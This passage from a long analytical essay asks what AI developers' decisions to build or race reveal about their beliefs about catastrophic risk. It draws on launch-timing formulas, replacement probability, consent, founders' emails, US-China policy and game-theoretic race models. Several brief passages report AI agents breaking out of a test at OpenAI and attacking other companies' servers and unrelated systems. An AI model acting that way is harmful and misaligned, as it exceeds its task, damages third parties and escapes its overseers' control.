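| A hundredth | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| A tenth | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Half | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| Nine tenths | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

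Other assumptions change the length of the delay but not the general pattern. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, discounting the future by 3% a year lengthens the delay from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the delay shortens to 6.7 years. If people also value each extra year less the more years they have, it lengthens to 8.4 years, and the risk at launch is still 21%.

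The assumption about deaths probably matters more. Bostrom's formula assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, because most people are fairly young. Fewer people would therefore die during a short delay than the formula implies. With the actual death rate and a risk that falls by a tenth each year, waiting another year is worthwhile while the risk is above about 7%, rather than 20%.

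Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore favors moving quickly until superintelligence is possible and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before deploying it widely. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", although he says the analysis does not support any particular policy by itself. A developer who followed this advice would race for years while believing the risk was high, and would behave differently from an unworried developer only when it came time to pause.

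### Whose lives count

The old and the sick have less time to wait, so Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, they should want an earlier launch. His formula says to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, m₁ is the chance with it, and r is the rate at which the risk falls. Bostrom publishes results for people with 40 years left, but the formula works for other ages too. Take again a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. A founder with 60 years left, thinking only of their own survival, should wait 12.7 years and launch at a risk of 13%. One with 10 years left should wait about four months and launch at 48%. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, similarly found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who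 value their own survival should accept more.

Wealth has the opposite effect in Jones's model, because rich people have less to gain from growth. With γ at 2, the cut-off for growth alone drops from 4.9% to about 0.5% for someone who consumes ten times as much as the average American, and rises to 10% for someone who consumes half the average. But a rich founder who expects AI to halve mortality could accept a risk of about 25%, since money doesn't protect anyone from death for long. Founders may also be bolder than other people. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones suggests that the entrepreneurs designing AI may not share the average person's tolerance for risk.

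In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) gives personal reasons for wanting fast medical progress. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. As a chief executive, he has an obvious interest in describing his company's work this way. But if the account is sincere, he puts a high value on medical progress, the benefit that raises the acceptable risk most in both calculations.

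The same essay calls for pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Amodei writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time. He thinks they can learn so much from current models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. That change could lead a founder to act differently even if their estimate of the risk stayed the same. In Bostrom's model, a founder with 40 years left who puts the risk at 10% should launch at once if research cuts it by a tenth each year, but should wait about 19 months if research halves it each year. Amodei's estimate may also have risen, since he reports new fears about AI speeding up its own development and about a swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked systems unrelated to their task.

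Founders, other living people, and people who might live in the future all have something to lose. Bostrom's earlier work emphasized that the number of future people could be enormous, and in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he wrote that counting only existing people is not the view he would endorse all things considered. Some critics there replied that existing people care whether humanity continues, so a calculation based on their lifespans leaves out part of what they want.

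In Jones's model, with γ at 2 and infinite consumption, giving future people more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality stays the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves mortality. It rises in the second case because every later generation would live longer too. If lifespans doubled forever and the future counted as much as the present, the total amount of life would double, so a 50% chance of losing everything would exactly offset the gain.

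Future people could have the longer lives that AI might bring even if it arrived later, so they would lose very little from a delay. Suppose superintelligence would prevent every death from the day of its launch. A year's delay would then mean about 62 million more deaths. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points. If 10 quadrillion possible future people also count, an estimate Bostrom once gave for Earth alone, a reduction of one in 160 million is enough. A founder who gives future people that much weight and thinks a delay would make AI even slightly safer has no reason to hurry, at least while there are no rivals.

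### Who agreed to the gamble?

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, but the driver at least asks, whereas AI companies have not asked the 8 billion people whose lives they may be risking. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* similarly notes that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% chance of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

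Bostrom argues that people can't stay safe by forgoing superintelligence, as a passenger can by refusing to board a plane, because without it they will die anyway, many of them soon. Patients with a fatal illness do accept drugs and operations that might kill them. Delay also affects people who never agreed to it, including some who would take the gamble if they could.

This is a good answer to the claim that waiting does no harm, but it doesn't show that a company may decide for everyone, since surgeons ask their patients before operating. Most people are also much less desperate than Bostrom's heart patient, who has months to live. In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and guesses that most people would refuse to take even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000.

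He asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population rather than of every person, since giving everyone a veto would forbid almost any large project. It is hard to know how such a vote would go. In a May 2026 US poll of 1,000 people, 35% agreed that AI's benefits outweigh its risks and 37% disagreed, according to Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026). The question did not mention extinction, and people in poorer countries have more to gain from growth.

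Even a risk that people had agreed to could add up if it were taken repeatedly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI development, a figure he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases.

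The consent objection is mainly about whether building frontier AI is right. It is evidence about the founder's beliefs only if the observer has a separate reason to think the founder would never impose a serious risk on others without asking.

### How much belief in risk is compatible with building?

If a founder builds AI without any pressure from rivals, an observer can conclude that the founder's estimate of the risk is below the highest risk the founder would accept. If the founder cares only about growth and has a γ of 3, that estimate must be below 1.9%. If γ is 2 and the founder expects AI to halve mortality, it need only be below 29%, so the founder could share Amodei's estimate of 25%, even if all of that were risk of extinction. A founder who wants to maximize the life expectancy of people now alive, and who thinks the only alternative is never building AI, could believe the risk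 is as high as 97% and still build.

Each of these figures is an upper limit, since a founder who sees no danger would build too. An observer could help narrow the range by finding out what risks the founder has accepted in their own medical treatment, or how much of their own money they have put into research on aging. Without such evidence, the observer can rule out little except that the founder thinks catastrophe is nearly certain.

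## What if the developer thinks someone else will build it anyway?

No AI company can choose a world without advanced AI just by stopping its own work, because its rivals may carry on. How much stopping would achieve depends on the replacement probability, q, the chance that others build the same technology at about the same time if this company abstains.

Developers have used a high q to justify building AI in two ways. The first is that AI is coming whatever the company does, so abstaining changes little. The second is that a more reckless or more hostile rival would otherwise build it, so taking part makes a catastrophe less likely, or leads to a better world if there is no catastrophe. People often give both reasons together, but only the second can make building good for the world.

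### A rule for deciding

Let a catastrophe be worth 0. A company should then build if

(1 − r_in)·V_in > q·(1 − r_out)·V_out + (1 − q)·V_0

Here r_in is the risk of catastrophe if the company takes part, and r_out is the risk if it abstains and others build. Both include catastrophes caused by any developer's models. V_in and V_out are the values of surviving in those two cases, and V_0 is the value of a world in which nobody builds.

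In this example, V_in is 1. The developer thinks its rivals would put AI to somewhat worse use, so V_out is 0.9, and that a world without advanced AI would miss some benefits, so V_0 is 0.95. A worried developer estimates the risk at 20% if it takes part and 25% if it leaves development to others. An unworried developer estimates 1% and 1.25%.

| Developer | Building | Abstaining, if q = 0.95 | Abstaining, if q = 0.3 |
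|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Unworried | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

The 0.69, for example, is 0.95 × 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.95. The worried developer builds when q is 0.95 and abstains when it is 0.3, with the break-even point near 0.55. The unworried developer builds in both cases and would even if q were zero. Racing therefore distinguishes the two only when q is below about 0.55.

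The developer's decision depends on its own estimate of q. If worried developers' estimates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 45 in 100 of them would race. An observer who was initially 50% confident that a developer was unworried should become 69% confident after seeing it race. If all the worried developers put q above 0.6, they would all race, and the observer would learn nothing from the decision.

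A founder without rivals at least reveals, by building, that their estimate of the risk is below some limit. Rivals can remove even that. Keep the same values and suppose the developer believes that taking part always cuts the risk by a fifth, as in both examples above. The highest risk at which it would still build rises quickly with q:

| q | Highest r_in at which the developer builds |
|---|---|
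| 0 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 0.7 | 40% |
| 0.8 or more | No limit |

If q is 0.95, a developer who expects a 60% chance of catastrophe with its participation and a 75% chance without it would still build. Such a developer would have very good reason to try to lower q, but observers could not infer its pessimism from its decision to build.

### How far inevitability goes by itself

Now suppose the developer claims no advantage over its rivals, so that the risk and the value of survival are the same whoever builds. Building then differs from abstaining by

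(1 − q)·[(1 − r) − V_0].

The sign of this expression doesn't depend on q. If building would be wrong for a founder without rivals, it is still wrong when q is 0.95, though less harmful. With a risk of 20%, building lowers expected value by 0.15 when nobody else would have built, and by 0.0075 when q is 0.95. The smaller loss is 0.75% of the value of survival, which for 8 billion people is comparable to 60 million lives.

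So believing that someone else will build it anyway isn't enough reason for a worried developer who cares equally about everyone to go ahead. It can be enough for one who also wants something else, such as money, fame or interesting work, because it reduces the harm they would add by taking part, which they weigh against those gains. The effect is strongest for individual employees. If one engineer declines a job, the company will probably hire another, so an engineer's q may be much closer to 1 than the company's. Yudkowsky and Soares, who describe engineers reasoning this way, think such explanations are overdone but contain some truth.

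Elon Musk has made a fairly pure version of this argument. In June 2025 he said that he had been dragging his feet on AI and robots because he didn't want to make the Terminator films real, but then realized that "it's happening whether I do it or not." He said he could be either a spectator or a participant, and preferred to participate. He thought AI would most likely be good for humanity, but added that even if it wasn't, he would like to be alive to see it. He didn't claim in that passage that his participation would make anyone safer.

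Under the "better us" argument, if others are certain to build, the worried developer in the first table gains 0.125 by taking part, with 0.05 from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.075 from the better use it expects to make of AI. More than half of its reason to build is therefore about who ends up in charge. A developer could have that reason without any fear of losing control of AI.

### Companies founded to get there before someone else

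OpenAI began with both arguments. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then at the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not." If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", according to *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, a copy of messages from public records published by the newsletter Internal Tech Emails. The technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, and the staff would get start-up-like pay.

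The email is better evidence than a press release because Altman wasn't writing for the public. But he was writing to Musk, a rich man who feared AI, and had reason to use arguments Musk would like. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some executives of the time raised money by telling funders that AI threatened the world, which the funders believed more sincerely than the executives did. Altman had also published the view that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", so the email was consistent with his public statements. Altman didn't explain in it what was wrong with Google, so it could have been written by someone who feared a careless Google or by someone who merely wanted to beat Google.

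Two later messages are slightly more informative. In June 2015, Altman suggested waiting until the laboratory was under way before releasing a letter calling for AI regulation, and Musk replied "Agree on all", as Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* shows. Regulation that restrained everyone could have lowered q, so people who saw a low q as their best hope might have released the letter first. Altman said he planned to present the constraints as something the laboratory's founders had been thinking about, which might have carried more weight. In November he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety, according to emails that OpenAI has published. A founder who saw no danger would have had less reason to offer that, although Altman again had to satisfy Musk.

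Musk's objection to Google was largely about power. In a 2016 email he wrote that DeepMind, the AI company Google had bought in 2014, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Tom's Hardware also reported his concern that Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. A dictatorship that used obedient AI would lower V_out without raising the risk of AI escaping control. Musk had also expressed fear of AI escaping control, so his founding of OpenAI is consistent with either worry or both.

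In 2021 Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and OpenAI became one of the rivals that a worried founder might want to improve on. Amodei (2026) gives the reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He thought a careful company could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without that company, which is the claim that r_in is below r_out. He expected a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety methods to compete for staff and customers. He writes that this does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

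Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September 2026, described Anthropic's thinking differently. According to a Chinese magazine profile, 笛苇's *“拔掉插头也没用”，AI吓跑工程师* (2026), he thinks many people at OpenAI have not really taken in what is at stake. He thinks people at Anthropic have, but feel locked into a race that "more responsible" people must win because other laboratories may not behave responsibly. The two accounts are partly compatible. Amodei concedes that a leading company has more influence over the others, and that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. Staff who accept the first point could easily come to treat being first as the aim. On either account, fear of AI is part of Anthropic's reason for building it.

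Musk left OpenAI a few years after helping to found it. Fortune (2023) reported that he had hoped it would be a counterweight to Google and later complained about what it had become. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking every laboratory for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In July he announced xAI, a new company to build such systems.

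This is what a worried person with a high q would do under the rule, though many people see it as plain hypocrisy. Such a person would prefer that everyone stopped but would build if they didn't. An unworried competitor also had reason to sign, since a pause would have held back OpenAI while a newcomer caught up. Musk's signature would have been much better evidence of fear if he had already had a leading model to pause. That July, Hagy (2023) described Musk and Altman as agreeing that AI could wipe out humanity and racing each other to build a superintelligent version that would not.

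Yudkowsky and Soares point out that engineers now often say they build AI because China would otherwise do it first, but that nobody gave this reason when OpenAI began. They conclude that engineers may have come up with it afterwards. They are right about China, but Altman's email contains the same argument about Google. The industry therefore probably didn't invent the argument recently to excuse itself. But the email also shows that founders have kept the conclusion while changing the rival, which someone who would have built AI anyway could easily do.

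They add that anyone who dreaded both outcomes would at least raise the idea of a treaty. Amodei now does something close to this, as he wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its chip export controls. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

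### When the rival is another country

Governments care about relative power even more than companies do, which makes their conduct harder to interpret. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause because China would not pause either. He also said that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won and that "nothing else would matter" if it pulled away (*Bessent Says it is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). In June, he had said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

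Taken literally, Bessent's statement sets V_out at 0, making a Chinese victory as bad as a catastrophe. With the other values unchanged, a government that put the risk from its own program at 20% should then build if it thought there was even a 16% chance that China would build. If that chance, q, were 95%, the government should build at any risk below about 95%. Bessent was making a political case and presumably didn't mean it so exactly. But the more a government fears its rival, the more danger from AI it will accept, and the less its racing shows about how dangerous it thinks AI is.

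American leaders' statements about the danger are more direct evidence. President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) reported that in October Bessent criticized AI "alarmism" but accepted that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable. These remarks suggest that both men believe the risk is low, but they are not conclusive either, because a government that has told the public it must win a race has a motive to play down the dangers of racing.

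On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". (His administration calls AI in general "super intelligence".) *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards, and would otherwise press ahead and police themselves. Amodei called the accord "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

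An unworried government could want such an accord to calm the public after a summer of AI accidents, and a worried one could want it as a first step. Signing required almost nothing of the government, so it reveals little about whether the government was worried. The accord might matter more for the companies' reasoning. If outside evaluators made every signatory equally careful, none could say its American rivals were more reckless. In the first example, r_out would fall from 25% to 20%, and the worried developer would need a q of about 0.65 rather than 0.55 to justify building. No Chinese company signed, so the accord doesn't affect the argument about China.

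### A hotline and a warning

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in the same month, and their governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two official texts are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "SI" for AI (both are quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. In November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Neither government committed to slowing down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

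A government would have little use for the channel unless it thought AI could cause a serious international incident, but it wouldn't need to believe anything more than that. AI agents had already broken out of a test at OpenAI that July and attacked another company's servers. If agents attacked a Chinese power grid in the same way, Beijing might mistake it for an American attack. Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems." Someone who worried about that would want a hotline even if they considered the idea of human extinction absurd. A hotline also doesn't slow either side down, so both can have one and keep racing, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons.

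China's clearest statement about extinction came on 16 November, in the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), 青原 warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay adds that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, called the essay's language the strongest on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) notes that others may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

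The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. Much of the rest is about the gap between rich and poor countries and the harm done by certain countries' export controls, an evident reference to American limits on selling advanced chips to China. The essay never calls on the United States to slow down, which would be odd if the warning were meant to bring that about. An observer might suspect such a motive because a country that is behind in a race has an interest in alarming the leader. The recommendations, which 求是网's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) repeats on the journal's website, are to keep AI under human control, leave room for industry to experiment, and begin international cooperation with uncontroversial subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief.

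In July the same website had carried a commentary on the OpenAI break-out, 钟言's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), which asks who should take the blame if AI escapes control. 钟言 accepts that the risk is real, blames the American preference for leaving AI to the market, and insists that refusing to develop AI is by no means the answer. Chinese officials thus appear to be warning publicly about survival while continuing to develop AI, much as Anthropic does. They also think the country's prosperity depends on AI, which gives them a reason to continue that Anthropic lacks. The essay makes it somewhat more likely that some people near the top of the party take extinction seriously, and China's continued development does little to reduce that likelihood.

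Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", though neither side gave much detail. This was a change from Trump's position in September. He may have become more concerned about AI, or only more confident that China would accept limits too. Under the rule, a lower q is enough to change what a government does, even if its estimate of the danger stays the same.

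### Would China really build it anyway?

Bessent stated China's intentions as a fact, but researchers disagree about them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States risks provoking the race it fears. But the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to train itself entirely, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. His impression is that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously but not yet AI far beyond it. If he is right, q might be close to 1 for very capable AI and much lower for superintelligence, which is what most people worried about extinction fear. A developer that uses one figure for both could underestimate how much its own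 restraint would achieve.

A developer also can't determine q just by watching its rivals race, because q is the chance that they would build if it stopped, and some may be racing only because it is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make this central to their case in *Against racing to AGI*. They allow that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but consider such certainty implausible because each side can influence the other through cooperation or deterrence. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the loser. If they are right about that, V_out is higher than Bessent implied and the case for building is weaker.

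The probability q also rises with the number of rivals. Suppose each rival independently has a 50% chance of building if a worried developer abstains. With one rival, q is 50%, and the developer in the first example should abstain. With two, q is 75%, and it should build. With five, q is 97%. So a founder who starts a new company because somebody will build AI anyway makes that more likely for everyone else. In 2015 Altman and Musk were mainly worried about Google. By 2023, partly because of what they did next, a founder could point to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The founders' argument has clearly become truer as more of them acted on it, though working out what happens when all the rivals reason this way at once requires equilibrium models.

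A developer who gives a high q, the probability that someone else would build it anyway, may be sincere. But nobody else can observe that estimate, and it conveniently excuses profitable conduct. An observer who hears "they would build it anyway" therefore has another private belief to check. If the observer thinks q is really 0.3, the developer may be unworried about catastrophic risk, or may be worried but overestimate the chance that its rivals would build it.

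### Can every company be the responsible one?

OpenAI's founders thought they would be better than Google, and Anthropic's thought they could improve on the existing companies. Companies that each claim to be the safest can't all be right, but a company can still lower the risk if it is safer than the rivals it would displace.

Suppose three companies are equally likely to build superintelligence first, and their systems would carry risks of 10%, 20% and 30%. The average risk is 20%. If the safest company left, the average would rise to 25%, so its participation lowers the risk. If the middle company left, the average would stay the same, and if the most dangerous left, it would fall to 15%. But all three might sincerely believe they were the one at 10%, because founders tend to be confident and each company knows its own precautions better than its rivals'. The company at 30% would then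 be raising the risk while sincerely trying to lower it.

The example ignores that each competitor speeds up development, which weakens the case for entering. It also ignores Amodei's "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's precautions. That would strengthen the case, because each company could lower the risk for all of them, and several could truthfully say that the world was safer with them in it. Amodei's evidence is mostly about hiring. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. Good habits could plausibly spread this way. But r_in is below r_out only if those habits reduce the risk by more than Anthropic's competition has increased it, and hiring stories can't show that.

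## How dangerous must AI seem before rivals stop racing?

A developer deciding alone can treat q, the chance that others would build AI anyway, as fixed, but its rivals are making similar estimates about the developer. Game theory studies such interdependent decisions. Its central idea is equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to describe how advocates of racing see the contest between two countries. If both countries hold back, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 2. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Whatever its rival does, a country does better by racing (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 0). So both race, and both end up worse off than if they had held back.

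A country can race in this game while knowing exactly how dangerous racing is, because the payoff of 2 already accounts for the danger. Greater danger would lower that payoff, and at some point the best choice would change. Researchers have used several models to try to find that point.

### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and much later work builds on this model. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team also chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

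A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Bessent's remarks about China come close to that view.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This is less odd than it sounds, since a laboratory may know what staff and computers it has without knowing how hard the problem is. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team trims its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e to the team, so it gains ε·s·e/μ. But it also makes disaster slightly more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop trimming when the gain equals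 the cost, at

s = μ/(e·n).

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(e·n), or zero if μ is at least e·n. With two teams (n = 2), an enmity of e = 1 and μ = 2, both teams take every precaution and there is no risk. Increasing the number of teams to five lowers the safety level to 0.4 and raises the risk to 60%. Each team is less likely to win when there are more competitors, so it has less to lose by making its own project more dangerous.

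Information about capabilities also increases the risk. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to make up for it. If everyone's capabilities are public, the strongest team can afford only as much safety as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so when the top two teams are almost level, the winner takes almost no precautions. With an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

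| Number of teams | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

But extra teams can make the race safer if capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

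Every team in this model understands the danger, yet with two teams and public capabilities, 42% of races end in disaster. Each team has a 29% chance of winning safely, compared with 50% if both had taken full precautions. An observer who saw the winner neglect safety would be wrong to conclude that it thought AI was harmless. A careful team could also mislead an observer, because with an enmity of 1, a team that leads by 1 takes every precaution and a team with no lead takes none, even if the two have the same beliefs and values.

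Teams can also become safer without becoming more afraid. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise that the winner will give part of its profits to good causes. If the winner must give away half, and all the teams value those causes as much as their own profits, losing matters half as much, so enmity falls from 1 to 0.5. With two teams and public capabilities, the risk falls from 42% to 23%.

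### When rivals can respond to each other

The teams in that model choose a safety level once and cannot react to what the others do. Real companies can speed up or slow down as they watch their rivals. In September 2026, the month Amodei called for pacing, the economists Fudenberg and Koh published a model of that situation. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

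Their model has two firms. At every moment, each sees the other's progress and chooses how fast to develop AI, from a standstill to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate below full speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm's AI stays at or below the level that safety research can handle. Above that level, there is a continuing chance of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's improves. Pacing means developing AI no faster than safety research advances.

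Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profits by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%, and safety research moves at half that speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by about 10% a year, and if both pace, by about 5%. Racing together therefore adds about five percentage points of growth, which is worth the danger only if the chance of disaster is below about 5% a year. Above this lower cut-off, both firms do better if both pace.

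The upper cut-off concerns a firm that is slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. By slowing to the speed of safety research, the leader avoids the danger until its rival catches up, but it gives up half of its own 20% growth. That is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is above about 10% a year. In symbols, the cut-offs are

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α,

where α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g is the speed of safety research as a share of full speed. If the danger grows as the firms get further ahead of safety research, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant chance of disaster that would make racing equally profitable.

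The next table shows what each firm would be worth, as a multiple of its current yearly profit, if it discounted future profits at 30% a year.

| Yearly chance of disaster while racing | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.3 | 4.0 | Racing but not pacing |
| 8% | 3.6 | 4.0 | Either one |
| 12% | 3.1 | 4.0 | Pacing but not racing |

At 8%, both firms would be worth about 12% more if both paced, and both know it. But if the firms are level, one that slows down alone loses profits without making anyone safer, because its rival's AI still puts both of them in danger. Even a firm with a small lead gains too little from slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that paces until its rival catches up earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. So with the same belief about the danger, both firms race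 if each expects the other to race, and both pace if each expects the other to pace for as long as it does so itself.

When rivals do each other more harm, there is a wider range of danger in which two firms could either race or pace. If a rival's progress lowered a firm's profits by 18% a year instead of 10%, the lower cut-off would fall to 1% and the upper one would stay at 10%, with both outcomes possible at almost any level in between.

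If both firms race in the original example, an observer can conclude only that they put the danger below about 10% a year. That is a very weak conclusion, because a 10% annual danger adds up to about 65% over a decade. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within ten years could be as low as about 1% a year, and even a 25% chance within ten years is less than 3% a year. At these growth rates, firms that held either belief would race even if they trusted each other completely.

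However, firms in this model treat the end of the world as no worse than bankruptcy. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they considered the harm to everyone else at all. An executive who fears for their family should therefore have lower cut-offs. The cut-offs rise with the growth that racing brings, so a firm whose profits depended more on its progress would tolerate more danger.

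### Other reasons a frightened firm might keep going

A firm in this model races freely as long as its AI is below the level that safety research can handle. A company might therefore be very afraid of the systems it expects in 2028 but see no danger in building this year's.

A firm may also race because it thinks safety research is too far behind. Pausing does not remove the danger from AI that already exists, and the firm's profits stop growing while it waits. In the 8% example, two firms that are level will pause if safety research can catch up within about a year and race if it would take longer.

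Faster safety research reduces what firms give up by pacing. If it allowed them to move at three-quarters of full speed instead of half, the cut-offs would fall from 5% and 10% to 2.5% and 5%. Firms that put the danger at 6% a year could sustain a race before the improvement but not after it, and an outside observer might mistakenly think they had become more worried. Amodei gives a reason of this kind for slowing down when he argues that researchers can now learn more from a slowdown than they could in 2023.

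The firms also need to know what their rivals are doing. Companies use their newest AI systems internally before releasing them, so a firm could break an agreement to pace and build a lead before anyone noticed. In one version of the model, each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay. Each paces until it sees the other speed up, then races forever. With the figures above and a danger of 8% a year, this threat keeps both firms pacing if the delay is shorter than about three and a half years. At 6% a year, the delay has to be shorter than about ten months. If the danger is above the upper cut-off, the firms can sustain pacing however long the delay is.

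Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators report on their unreleased models. Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals made races more dangerous, but in their analysis, teams choose only once. A team that learns its rival is close can cut corners on safety, but it can't threaten to retaliate later. When firms make many decisions, each can use the information to check that the other is keeping its side of the bargain.

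### How people behave in a simplified race

In models, players work out their best replies, but real people may not. To see how people behave, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and 340 completed the study. They paired the participants and asked each to play a company. In every round, participants chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid slightly more. The game had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round.

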